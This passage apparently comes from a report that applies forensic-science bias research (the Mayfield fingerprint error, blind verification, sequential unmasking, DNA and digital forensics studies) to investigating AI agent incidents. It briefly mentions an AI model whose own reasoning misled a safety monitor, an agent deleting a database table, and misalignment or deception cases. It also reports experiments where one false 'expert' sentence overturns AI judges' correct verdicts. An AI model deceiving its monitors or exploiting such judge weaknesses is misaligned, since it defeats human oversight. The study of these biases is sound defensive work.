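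| Kenneth Moses, the court's expert | The FBI had identified Mayfield | Match |
| The Spanish police | The FBI had identified Mayfield, and their other suspects were local Moroccans | No match |

After the error, the FBI convened a panel of outside experts, who thought that knowing Green's conclusion had "tainted" the checks by Massey and Wieners. The Inspector General did not find enough evidence to conclude that the verification procedure had caused the error. Massey declined to be interviewed and left no notes, but he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, and colleagues said that another examiner's opinion would not sway him. Wieners admitted that his respect for the other two had biased him, but his review was informal. Moses made the same mistake even though he had no FBI colleagues to please.

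Moses's mistake is weaker evidence for the procedure than the Inspector General suggested. He was under no pressure to agree, but he knew the FBI had identified the print as Mayfield's. He later said that on finding eight matching points, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". The FBI Laboratory had also recommended him, although Mayfield's lawyers chose him from three names. On the other hand, the two fingerprints were so alike that an examiner who knew nothing about the case might also have matched them. The FBI did not give them to such an examiner before the error became known, so we can't know how much difference blind verification would have made.

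Examiners at the laboratory seemed to find it hard to disagree. Two other examiners who had looked at the prints informally noticed differences that worried them, but both gave the prints back without reaching a conclusion. One thought he might have mentioned his concerns in passing. Wieners told the Inspector General that he had not had to settle any refused verifications since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. That may be because the first examiners were very careful, or because the verifiers were too willing to agree.

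### The Spanish doubts and Mayfield's religion

The Spanish police reported on 13 April that the print was not a match. Two days later, the FBI Laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident", without finding out why the Spanish disagreed. The Inspector General blamed the laboratory's overconfidence in its own examiners, and thought it should have learned the reasons first and then given the prints to someone who had not yet taken a position. Instead, Wieners flew to Madrid to present the FBI's case. He also told a prosecutor that the Spanish had ignored the tiniest details because they had less expertise, but those details later proved worthless.

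The Spanish police knew the FBI's conclusion and still rejected it. But they first doubted it because they were surprised that an American's fingerprint would turn up among their suspects. That is context about the case, and a suspect's nationality, like his religion, has nothing to do with whether two fingerprints match. The context happened to point them towards the right answer, while similar reasoning about who was a plausible terrorist made the FBI slower to admit its mistake.

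Mayfield is a Muslim, and his lawsuit alleged that this had influenced the examiners. The Inspector General found that they did not know his religion when they made the identification. By the time the Spanish objected, the examiners had learned that he was a Muslim, that he had contacts with terrorism suspects and that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical and caught the error if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements. The Inspector General concluded that Mayfield's religion probably contributed to the failure to reconsider the identification, along with his work for the convicted terrorist and other facts from the investigation, but that it was not the sole or main reason.

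This is contextual bias, because none of these facts could help an examiner compare two fingerprints. It also leads to double counting. The agents in Oregon treated the fingerprint match as independent evidence against Mayfield, while the examiners trusted the match more because of what the agents had found.

### The FBI's first explanation of the error

The FBI initially blamed the quality of the image that Spain had sent, so it rechecked 16 other identifications made from digital images and found no mistakes. The Inspector General's *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification* (2006) pointed out that image quality had not caused the error, so the recheck did not address any important cause. The FBI later had examiners recheck 174 identifications that came from a database search and a single print. As in the first recheck, the examiners did not know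 the original conclusions, and they confirmed every one. That suggests such errors are rare, although two examiners from the same laboratory can agree on a wrong answer.

The laboratory had also asked Green, Massey and Wieners to explain their own mistake. Each wrote that he should have judged the print unusable. The print can't have been unusable, because other FBI examiners used it to identify Daoud. The Inspector General recommended that examiners not involved in an error determine its causes.

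### Old matches under a false label

The Mayfield case inspired an experiment by Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, which tested whether experts would change their minds about a pair of prints if they heard a different story about it. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, David Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain they would not and told Itiel Dror not to waste his time.

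The researchers recruited five experts with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed to be tested within the next year without being told when. For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints that that expert had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. Two other experts confirmed all five matches without knowing anything about the cases. A colleague then gave each expert the old pair and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, but told them to ignore this background and judge only the prints.

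Only one of the five still called the pair a match. Three said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

The experiment tested only five experts and had no control group who saw their old prints again without the false label, so some might have changed their minds anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite later research in which examiners who saw the same evidence twice changed their conclusion about 10% of the time. At that rate, the chance that at least four out of five would change is about one in 2,000, so the label probably did matter. The experiment doesn't show how often weaker hints have the same effect. Telling examiners that the FBI got a match wrong nearly tells them the answer. Few examiners receive such a strong hint in ordinary work, but a second examiner who learns that a respected colleague has found a match receives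 one almost as strong.

### How blind verification works

The FBI had adopted blind verification by the time of the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). The procedure has five steps:

1. The first examiner studies the print from the crime scene, compares it with the suspect's and records a conclusion.
2. A supervisor chooses the second examiner from a different team, so that the second is less likely to have overheard anything about the case.
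3. The second examiner receives unmarked photographs. Screen images from the database would reveal that the computer had proposed a candidate.
4. The second examiner records the features of the crime-scene print, then looks at the suspect's print, compares the two and writes down a conclusion.
5. If the examiners disagree, they study each other's work and discuss it, and managers step in if they can't settle the matter. Any identification that needed this process goes through another blind check before the laboratory reports it.

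Hiding the first examiner's conclusion would not be enough if the laboratory sent only matches for checking, because the second examiner could guess it. The Inspector General had suggested mixing in decoys, pairs of prints that did not match, but the laboratory found that preparing them took too long. Instead, it also sends some real cases in which the first examiner ruled the suspect out or could not decide. Similarly, a reviewer who receives only transcripts of disasters could guess that somebody suspects the agent.

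The laboratory requires blind checks mainly where a conclusion depends on a single print. When verifying other identifications, the second examiner still knows the first examiner's result.

The fifth step is the most doubtful. The Inspector General had warned that the first examiner might talk the second into agreeing, and recommended giving disputed prints to new examiners. The laboratory still lets the two examiners discuss disputed prints, but it now records every disagreement in the case file. All the examiners interviewed for the 2011 review had disagreed with a colleague at least a few times, whereas refusals to verify had previously been extremely rare. They also said they could not guess the first examiner's conclusion. Having them guess and counting how often they were right would have been more convincing.

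### Why two opinions can be little better than one

Suppose that each of two examiners errs with probability *e*, and that their errors have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, one examiner's error makes the other's no more likely. If *r* is 1, they always err on the same cases. The probability that both err is:

*e*² + *r* · *e*(1 − *e*)

The first term is the chance that two independent examiners would both err. The second is the extra chance that comes from their tendency to err together. If each examiner is wrong 10% of the time, the results are:

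| Correlation of errors | Both examiners err | Share of the first examiner's errors that the second avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | None |

Correlation matters even more when errors are rare. If each examiner is wrong once in 1,000 cases, two independent examiners will both be wrong once in a million. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will be wrong about once in 2,000 cases, which is only half as often as one examiner alone.

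Blind verification reduces the correlated errors that come from knowing a colleague's answer. It does not reduce errors that come from shared training or from evidence that would mislead anyone, such as the ten similar points on Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints. It would not have helped Anthropic's monitor either, because Mythos 5's own reasoning in the transcript misled the monitor.

The best evidence about fingerprint examiners' errors comes from an FBI-sponsored study, *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011). In the study, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints, chosen to resemble the results of a large database search. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons of prints from different people, and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same person. Of the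 examiners, 85% wrongly ruled out a match at least once.

Five examiners made only six false matches between them, and no two examiners made the same one. Ulery and colleagues concluded that an independent recheck would have caught all six, along with most of the missed matches. This is encouraging, but six errors are too few to give a good estimate of how correlated examiners' errors are. The participants were volunteers who knew they were taking a test, and nobody told them what a colleague had found. The study therefore shows what blind rechecks might achieve, but provides little evidence about how well ordinary verification works.

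The study also suggests that the FBI was checking only some of the conclusions that needed it. In 2011 the laboratory required a second examiner to check every match, but usually not when the first examiner had ruled a suspect out, although the study found far more wrongful exclusions than false matches. This priority makes sense if the main fear is jailing an innocent person. Investigators of agent incidents would be doing the same if they checked every finding of misalignment but not findings of an honest mistake, and some dangerous models would stay in use as a result.

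### The national reports and the resistance to them

*Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a 2009 report by the National Academy of Sciences, concluded that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with a high degree of certainty. The report recommended research into examiners' biases and error rates, and procedures to reduce both. It also recommended that Congress create an independent national institute for forensic science and pay states to take their laboratories out of the control of police and prosecutors.

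In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology accepted that fingerprint comparison was a valid method, but wanted juries to hear that false matches were more common than they might expect. It calculated that the rate could be as high as one in 306 based on the FBI-sponsored study, and one in 18 based on a smaller study by the Miami-Dade police, though many of the errors in the smaller study may have been clerical. These are cautious upper limits and exclude inconclusive answers, which is why the first is higher than the 0.1% that Ulery and colleagues reported. The council also wanted examiners to record their analysis of a crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's, and to disclose whether they had known other facts about the case. It said that people with no stake in the results should run or oversee accuracy studies.

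Many examiners objected to the idea of an error rate. They had traditionally held that their method was infallible and that only people made mistakes. The FBI Laboratory softened this position, but as the Inspector General reported in 2011, it still maintained that the method had no calculable error rate because it had no inherent error. Separating the method's errors from the examiner's is of little use to a defendant, because the method always requires an examiner.

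Prosecutors attacked the 2016 report more directly. The National District Attorneys Association accused the advisers of ignoring large bodies of research. The FBI called some of the report's claims unsupported, and Attorney General Loretta Lynch said that the Justice Department would not adopt its recommendations about which evidence courts should admit. Some of this opposition has a reasonable basis, because a few studies with volunteers can't establish the error rate of a particular laboratory, but that is also a reason to test laboratories with disguised cases.

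Examiners adopted some of the reforms anyway. FBI examiners stopped testifying that they were "100% certain", and in 2010 their main professional association lifted its ban on describing a match as probable. The institutional changes were much harder. Congress never created the national institute, and the Justice Department let a commission on forensic science expire in 2017. Most public crime laboratories stayed under the control of law enforcement.

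Houston's laboratory was an exception. It became independent of the police in 2014 and began slipping mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work to test them without their knowledge. Washington, D.C., also had an independent laboratory, but it lost its accreditation in 2021 after experts working for prosecutors accused its managers of concealing conflicting results in a firearms case. Independence from the police removes one source of pressure on a laboratory, but its managers may still want to protect their reputations.

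## Sequential unmasking and its use in forensic laboratories

Blind verification hides one examiner's conclusion from another, but both may still know that the suspect has confessed. Sequential unmasking controls the other information examiners receive. Each examiner gets information in a fixed order and writes down a conclusion before seeing the next item. Researchers have good evidence that irrelevant details can sway forensic examiners, but much less evidence that sequential unmasking reduces mistakes in real cases.

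### How one fact gets counted twice

Suppose that one in ten incidents of a certain kind involves misalignment, so the odds are 1 to 9 before anyone looks into a particular one. (All the figures in this example are invented.) An investigator learns that the model had also misbehaved a month earlier, which is three times as common in cases of misalignment as in cases of honest mistake. A colleague reads the transcript and finds an ambiguous remark, which is twice as common in cases of misalignment. If the two facts are otherwise unrelated, the investigator can multiply the odds by both numbers:

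1/9 × 3 × 2 = 2/3

Odds of 2 to 3 mean a 40% chance of misalignment.

Now suppose the colleague had also heard about the earlier misbehaviour. The remark looks more sinister to someone who knows the model's record, so the colleague reports that it is six times as common in cases of misalignment. The investigator takes this figure at face value:

1/9 × 3 × 6 = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 mean a 67% chance. The colleague's figure of six is the remark's real weight, two, multiplied by the record's weight, three, so the record has counted twice. An incident that was probably a mistake now looks like probable misalignment, even though nobody lied or miscalculated.

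The same error can also lead investigators to clear a model. If a spotless record made misalignment a third as likely, the correct probability of misalignment would be about 7%, but counting the record twice would give about 2%.

The investigator was right to consider the model's record, which is relevant to what happened. The problem was that the record also affected the colleague's reading of the transcript. Under sequential unmasking, the colleague would have written down that reading before learning about the record.

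### The 2008 proposal for DNA

DNA analysts have to make this kind of judgement when a sample contains DNA from several people. A DNA profile lists the variants, called alleles, that a person has at certain places in the genome. A mixed sample contains alleles from all the contributors, and the test may miss the faint ones. An analyst who already has the suspect's profile can explain away a missing suspect allele as one the test failed to detect, and an extra allele as somebody else's.

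Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed that analysts work in this order:

1. The analyst lists the alleles in the crime-scene sample, estimates how many people contributed to it and judges how likely the test was to have missed something. The analyst also records which alleles would include or exclude a person.
2. The analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim of a sexual assault, and updates the record of what the unknown person's profile could be.
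3. The laboratory calculates how common people with a fitting profile are in the population.
4. The analyst sees the suspects' profiles and checks whether they fit what is already on paper.

A case manager, who knows all the details of the case, decides what to test and passes on only what the analyst needs. Krane and colleagues pointed out that laboratories already interpret samples without a suspect's profile whenever they search a database for an unknown offender. They acknowledged that a case manager might accidentally reveal other information to the analyst, and thought laboratories might eventually have to reorganise to prevent this.

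### Limits on changing one's mind

The 2008 proposal let analysts revise their first reading as often as they liked after seeing the suspect's profile, as long as they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documenting a biased change makes it easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, also has examiners record how confident they are in each part of their first reading.

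An examiner can then easily justify changing a reading that was tentative from the start. For a confident reading, the laboratory could require a blind check by another examiner or forbid changes. Dror and colleagues also suggested capping the number of changes, or letting examiners add to their first reading but not delete from it. A strict cap would have stopped Terry Green from revising most of his original reading to fit Mayfield's print.

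A cap on changes would sometimes preserve a mistake, because the suspect's print can alert an examiner to a real feature they had missed. Confidence ratings seem a better solution, since they show which changes most need explaining. And if an examiner gives most of a print low ratings, the laboratory can have several people read it independently before anyone sees a suspect's print.

### Ranking information for any kind of case

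These methods suit work in which an examiner compares a trace with a suspect's sample. A pathologist or a digital forensics examiner often has no such sample. In 2021 Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka expanded the methods to cover any kind of forensic work. They also wanted to reduce inconsistency between examiners, which exists even without bias.

*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) explains the three criteria that determine the order in which examiners see information. Biasing power is how strongly an item might push an examiner towards one conclusion. Objectivity is high when an item can mean very few things, whatever the examiner believes. Relevance is how central the item is to the task. Examiners start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For example, a forensic pathologist would examine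 the body before reading about the case. Similarly, *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) recommends that detectives watch camera footage before reading witness statements.

Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the criteria into a worksheet. Whoever receives the case lists each item and its source, scores it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, explains the scores and records how the laboratory will limit any harm. Higher scores are worse, so this table of their suggested scores uses the headings "subjectivity" and "irrelevance".

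| Item | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | How a laboratory could handle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 | The examiner studies it first and records what it shows |
| Comparison with the suspect's print | 4 | 4 | 1 | The examiner makes it only after finishing that record |
| Ranking from a database search | 4 | 4 | 3 | Another analyst runs the search and shuffles the candidates, then reveals the ranking after the first comparison |
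| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 | The case manager withholds it |
| The suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 | The case manager withholds it |
| Which side hired the examiner | 4 | 1 | 5 | The case manager withholds it if possible |

The three scores are less precise than they look. Quigley-McBride and colleagues based them on published experiments, but they are still suggestions, and laboratories have no formula for combining them. The researchers also let laboratories decide what score is high enough that an examiner should never see the item.

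The worksheet is most useful as a record of what the examiner knew and when, which a defence lawyer can read. Quigley-McBride and colleagues also cite research in which mock jurors gave more weight to experts who had followed procedures to reduce bias. The extra weight is a benefit only if the procedures make experts more accurate.

### Seventeen analysts and the case of Kerry Robinson

Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, tested whether context might have affected the DNA analysis in a real case, a gang rape in the US state of Georgia. One of the attackers had named other men in return for a lighter sentence. State law required the prosecution to have evidence supporting his testimony, so the DNA result was critical. The original analysts concluded that they could not exclude one of the men he named, Kerry Robinson, as a source of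 DNA in the mixture.

Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts at another laboratory, who averaged nearly nine years' experience. The analysts had the technical details but knew nothing about the plea deal. Twelve excluded Robinson, four found the data inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts.

The experiment shows clearly that analysts disagree about difficult mixtures, since all 17 worked in one laboratory under the same guidelines. It is weaker evidence that context caused the original conclusion. Dror and Hampikian did not give a second group the same data and tell them about the plea deal, so they could not separate the effect of context from differences between the laboratories. One of the 17 also reached the original conclusion without any context, so the original analysts might have done so too.

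The majority appear to have been right about Robinson. A judge threw out his conviction in January 2020 after new analysis of the DNA, when he had already spent 17 years in prison, according to News4JAX's *DNA analysis clears Georgia man who served 17 years in wrongful rape* (2020). Hampikian was not a neutral observer. The Georgia Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, later helped pay for him to travel to Georgia, according to the National Registry of Exonerations. That connection may have influenced his choice of case, but not the conclusions of the 17 other analysts.

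### One disk image and four stories

Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror (2021) ran the experiment that most resembles reading an agent's logs. They gave 53 digital forensics examiners from eight countries the same basic scenario and the same copy of a work computer's files, and asked them to investigate a leak of confidential information. Scottish Legal News' *Study reveals worrying biases of forensics experts* reports that some examiners were also told that the suspect had confessed, that she had a strong motive, or that the police thought somebody had framed her. A control group received no extra information.

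The researchers had identified 11 relevant traces in the files, such as emails, documents and chats. None was complex, but no examiner found all 11. According to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*, 26% found four or fewer, 66% found between five and eight, and 8% found nine or ten.

Examiners who thought the suspect had been framed found the fewest traces. Those who had heard about her motive, a dispute over wages in which she had sided with the workers, found the most. The story therefore affected what examiners noticed, before they interpreted it. An investigator who expects a coding agent to be innocent might likewise stop searching a long transcript too early.

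However, the examiners who heard about the confession found about as many traces as the control group. If stronger hints caused more bias, those examiners should have found the most. Perhaps some thought that a confession left less to look for, but the groups had only about 13 people each, so the pattern could be partly due to chance.

Disagreement between examiners is at least as worrying as the bias. Sunde and Dror measured how consistent examiners were when given the same story, on a scale where 0.8 is strong and anything below 0.667 is inadequate. The best groups scored 0.51 and 0.44 for noticing traces. Bastian, in *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability*, adds that agreement was also low on what the traces meant and on the final conclusions.

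The control group missed traces too, so withholding the story would not have fixed the problem. A second reader might help more. Suppose each reader has a 60% chance of finding any given trace, roughly the middle of the range in the experiment. If their misses were independent, two readers would find 84% of the traces between them, and three would find 94%. The real gain would be smaller because readers tend to miss the same difficult traces.

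Examiners' reports may also hide how uncertain their conclusions are. Sunde and Franqueira describe another study by Sunde, in which digital examiners all analysed the same evidence file. Their reports tended to state conclusions categorically and to discuss only one explanation.

### How strong is the evidence for the method?

Many other experiments have found bias of this kind. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko that found 29 studies, covering 14 forensic disciplines, in which confirmation bias had an effect. But these studies mostly examine the bias rather than ways to reduce it.

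Critics raised this difficulty as soon as Krane and colleagues published their proposal. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, agreed with the principle but pointed out that nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased, so laboratories that adopted the method wouldn't know whether it had helped.

Brent Ostrum, a forensic document examiner, then reviewed the studies that Krane and colleagues had cited. Several had used students as participants. One of the largest, with 180 mental health experts, had found no significant bias. The two with qualified fingerprint examiners had only five and six participants. Ostrum wanted more research before laboratories began "fixing" something that might not need it.

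Krane and colleagues replied that one group of supposed students had included four document examiners qualified to testify in court. In that experiment, six people compared forged cheques with one suspect's handwriting after hearing incriminating information, and four wrongly concluded that the suspect had signed them. Another six, who heard nothing about the case and had handwriting from three suspects, all answered correctly. The second group had more suspects as well as less information, and either difference could explain the result.

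Their other main example is weaker. In an experiment on the effect of context, six fingerprint examiners changed six of 48 earlier decisions, or 12.5%. That is little more than the 10% or so expected when examiners see the same prints again with no change in context.

The most direct test of whether receiving irrelevant information later reduces bias was disappointing. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere had 308 lay people use a standard scoring tool to help estimate how likely a fictional offender was to commit another crime. Irrelevant information about the offender biased their estimates just as much when they received it after using the tool as when they received it before.

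Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who had each helped develop the expanded method or its worksheet, objected that the method calls for leaving irrelevant information out, not presenting it later. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, replied that psychologists who assess offenders have little guidance on what is relevant, so they often see irrelevant information anyway. People who investigate agent incidents also have little guidance on relevance and often see irrelevant information as a result.

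It probably matters more that every participant in the experiment learned the correct score after using the tool. This gave everyone the same starting point, but it also removed most of the benefit a good order could have had, which is to protect the score from bias. The participants then gave their final estimates with the irrelevant information fresh in their minds. The experiment therefore shows that an early, careful judgement won't protect a later one. Whoever makes the final decision needs to see the early judgement as the examiner first wrote it.

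### Fake cases in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center offers some evidence from ordinary casework. Houston's police used to run the city's crime laboratory and had to close its DNA section in 2002 after a damning audit. Since the laboratory became independent in 2014, its case managers have handled much of the contact with police and prosecutors, so analysts have less reason to talk to investigators directly.

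The laboratory also tests its analysts with fake cases. Accredited laboratories must run proficiency tests, but the analysts usually know when they are taking one. *Blind testing in firearms* points out that such tests differ from normal cases in their packaging and paperwork, and that people may behave differently when they know somebody is checking.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains how Houston avoids this. Staff in a separate quality division study how evidence normally reaches each section of the laboratory, then create samples and submit them as if they were real cases, sometimes with help from the police. The programme covers drugs, toxicology, firearms, fingerprints, DNA, and audio and video evidence.

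In about its first three years, the quality division submitted 973 samples. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised 51 of those as fake, or just under 6%. The true figure may be higher, since analysts don't have to report their suspicions. Even so, the laboratory can test its staff without most of them noticing.

The firearms results include 570 conclusions from 51 fake cases between December 2015 and June 2021. Examiners never wrongly linked two items to the same gun or wrongly ruled out a link. Even if all 570 were independent comparisons, this would be compatible with an error rate of up to about one in 190. The examiners also answered "inconclusive" in 40% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer. Some of the evidence was poor, so caution was often reasonable, but examiners can also avoid recorded errors by answering "inconclusive" when a decision is difficult.

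These figures measure accuracy, not bias. They can't show whether the case managers help, because Houston did not compare the results with those of analysts who knew more about their cases. The laboratory could find out by attaching different background stories to identical fake cases. That would repeat Sunde and Dror's experiment, but with examiners who thought they were doing ordinary work, which would answer the objection that examiners behave differently in a study.

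### Other laboratories, standards and costs

Dror notes that the FBI moved towards examining the crime-scene print first partly because of the Inspector General's criticism of circular reasoning in the Mayfield case. Quigley-McBride and colleagues report that a growing number of laboratories use some form of sequential unmasking, but that few have published accounts of how they do it. They cite examples from firearms examination, bloodstain analysis and forensic entomology, the study of insects found on bodies. *Science serving justice* mentions a tool that Camilleri and colleagues developed and put into practice. Laboratories can use it to assess the risk of bias and remove irrelevant details from case files.

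Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study from real firearms casework, which supports their view that reviewers tend to agree with a colleague whose conclusion they know. This is some evidence that biases found in experiments also occur in ordinary work. But more disagreement between reviewers does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes, because the right answer in real cases is usually unknown.

Official bodies have adopted the principle, but laboratories have been slower to measure its effects. In 2015 the National Commission on Forensic Science, an American advisory body, called for examiners to rely only on task-relevant information. ISO 21043, an international standard whose parts on analysis, interpretation and reporting appeared in 2025, gives laboratories common requirements for forensic work. An auditor can check whether a laboratory follows such a standard, but compliance doesn't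 show that the laboratory's conclusions are right.

Krane and colleagues argued that laboratories should not wait for more evidence, because sequential unmasking costs virtually nothing. That cost estimate is plausible for the simplest version, in which an examiner finishes one document before opening another. Fuller versions need a case manager and sometimes a second analyst to run searches. A laboratory with only one specialist in a field may have nobody else who can read the case file and decide what that specialist needs.

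### Do examiners need context?

In 2010 the criminalist John Thornton published a letter rejecting "working blind" as a cure for contextual bias. Supporters of his position argue that examiners who know the case choose better tests and reach more accurate conclusions. For example, an analyst may need to know what a stain was on to extract the DNA properly.

Krane and colleagues had anticipated this by letting the case manager choose the tests. Linear sequential unmasking also delays relevant information rather than withholding it. But neither answer works well if no single person can decide in advance what will matter. *Decision-making at the crime scene* concludes that it is unclear how the expanded method could work for crime scene investigators. They may need to know what reportedly happened in order to decide where to look or to keep themselves safe.

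A harder version of the objection is that irrelevant information can sometimes make an examiner's conclusion more accurate. In the invented example, the colleague who knew about the model's record gave the remark a weight of six, which is correct for the record and the remark together. The error arose only because the colleague presented six as the weight of the remark alone and the investigator then counted the record again. William Thompson, who helped write both the 2008 and 2015 proposals, has called this the criminalist's paradox: examiners may be right more often if they use information from the rest of the case, but their findings are then less useful to the people who have to weigh all the evidence.

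Thompson has also modelled what happens when context makes examiners readier to declare a match. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports that even a small reduction in the evidence they require can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. This result comes from a mathematical model, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

The paradox suggests that investigators should divide the work: one should read the evidence, and another should combine it with everything else. But withholding too much information can also mislead the person reading the evidence. This may have happened when Anthropic had fresh instances of Mythos 5 judge tool outputs without seeing the prompt.

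Which information is relevant also depends on the question. In the furniture retailer's case, someone judging what the agent knew would need the engineer's instruction and everything the agent had read before it deleted the table. The number of customers affected would only make the deletion look more reckless. Someone judging whether the access key was too broad would need the retailer's security settings but not the agent's reasoning. A case manager who gave both the same file would bias one of them or leave one without necessary evidence.

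## AI models as investigators

The transcripts of a large agent incident are often too long and numerous for people to read, so models do much of the reading. METR and Redwood left most of their analysis at OpenAI to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's monitor missed most of an attack because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning. Researchers have since measured how easily irrelevant information sways such a model and how well it can find where a run went wrong.

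### One false note from an expert

A model that evaluates another model's work is called a judge. Tools should make judges more reliable, because they can open the database or run the tests instead of trusting the transcript. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa et al., 2026) tested whether tools also protect judges from bias.

Four models served as judges: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge decided whether agents had completed tasks from five datasets, which covered databases, files, claims on the web, command-line work and software bugs. Automatic checks supplied the right answers.

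Each judge examined every run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with one sentence added to the judge's instructions. In it, they claimed that a domain expert, who did not exist, had already reviewed the run and was confident that the agent had left some requirements unmet (or, in the reverse version, had met them all). This claim always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so it was false whenever the judge had been right.

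| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned (average of the five datasets) | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy if a false note accompanied every correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40% | 76% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 72% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 71% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 75% | 67% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. The figures behind the averages range from 3% for Sonnet on software bugs to 77% for Qwen on databases, though the 77% comes from only 47 verdicts.

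A judge that is right 76% of the time should usually defer to an independent expert who is right 90% of the time. But some judges deferred even after finding evidence that settled the question. In one run, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived but still failed the agent, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence".

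### How the judges failed

Brown and colleagues had three models compare the judges' reasoning with and without the note, and sort the failures into three kinds:

- Over-trust: the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it to agree with the note, as with the customer records.
- Hallucination: the judge invented evidence or a requirement. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then failed it on the theory that the official check would look in a different folder.
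- Under-investigation: the judge stopped looking too soon. One agent was supposed to analyse about 240,000 salaries but had made up a table of 12. Without the note, the judge counted the rows in the real table and caught this. With a note saying that the work was complete, it never looked at the real table and rated the work 95% complete.

Over-trust made up 67% of Sonnet's failures and 75% of Opus's, while the open-weight judges' failures were more evenly spread. Three people who independently labelled 97 failures also found that most (73%) were over-trust. They found nine hallucinations, compared with the 26 found by the models.

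In runs with more steps, the two Claude judges abandoned correct verdicts more often, while the open-weight judges did so less often. If a judge's main fault is overriding the evidence it has found, finding more evidence may not help. However, the researchers did not control how long the judges worked. A judge that finds evidence against an expert's opinion may keep checking because of the conflict, so the extra work may not have caused the errors.

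### Which notes did most harm

To compare wordings of a note, the researchers gave Sonnet transcripts of failed runs and a list of possible errors to mark. They then measured the share of previously unmarked errors that each wording led Sonnet to report.

Sonnet added 65% of the errors when the note asserted that they were present, but 22% when the note only said that they should be checked. In a separate comparison of sources, a claim from a domain expert had about twice the effect of one from another AI judge (80% against 38%). The word "definitely" had nearly three times the effect of "possibly". This test had no answer key, so some of the added errors may have been real, but that can't explain why the same transcripts produced such different results.

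Weak hints also changed verdicts. In the original pass-or-fail test, an average of 11% of correct verdicts flipped after someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" said the agent might not have finished.

False notes alleging failure did more harm than false notes alleging success in four of the five datasets. On the file tasks, notes alleging failure overturned 50% of correct verdicts, compared with 18% for notes alleging success. The exception was software bugs (21% compared with 36%), possibly because those transcripts often included passing tests, which a judge could not easily dismiss. This bias towards finding failure is especially concerning in incident investigations, where the instructions nearly always say that something went wrong. An investigator who tells a model to find where the agent deceived its user will probably get more findings of deception than one who asks whether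 it did.

### Warnings and locked notes

The most effective of four remedies was a single line telling Sonnet that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. This warning cut the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%. Making the judge cite evidence for each requirement cut that share only to 16%. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note it had to counter, so it may work less well against other biases.

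The warning also reduced how often the note corrected a judge that had been wrong, from 30% of such cases to 12%. Brown and colleagues therefore argue that judges should learn to weigh earlier opinions rather than simply have them hidden. About a third of the corrections came from a useful new check. But the note was, by design, true every time the judge was wrong, and real notes will be less reliable.

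Investigators could avoid most of this trade-off by recording the judge's verdict before revealing the note, as in sequential unmasking. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a related idea on five small open models. The models compared pairs of summaries that had the same content but false labels for the kind of system that wrote each one. When shown the true labels, the models changed their verdicts 76–85% of the time. That fell to 5–22% when they had first written notes with supporting quotations and could not edit them later. Some of this improvement may be because models with locked notes called most of these pairs ties, which left fewer preferences for a label to reverse.

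### Comparison with experiments on people

The false note resembles the false Madrid label in Dror, Charlton and Péron's fingerprint experiment. Because the judge model kept no memory between attempts, Brown and colleagues could give it the same evidence with and without the note, on nearly 1,000 runs. The experiments on fingerprint and digital forensics examiners were far smaller.

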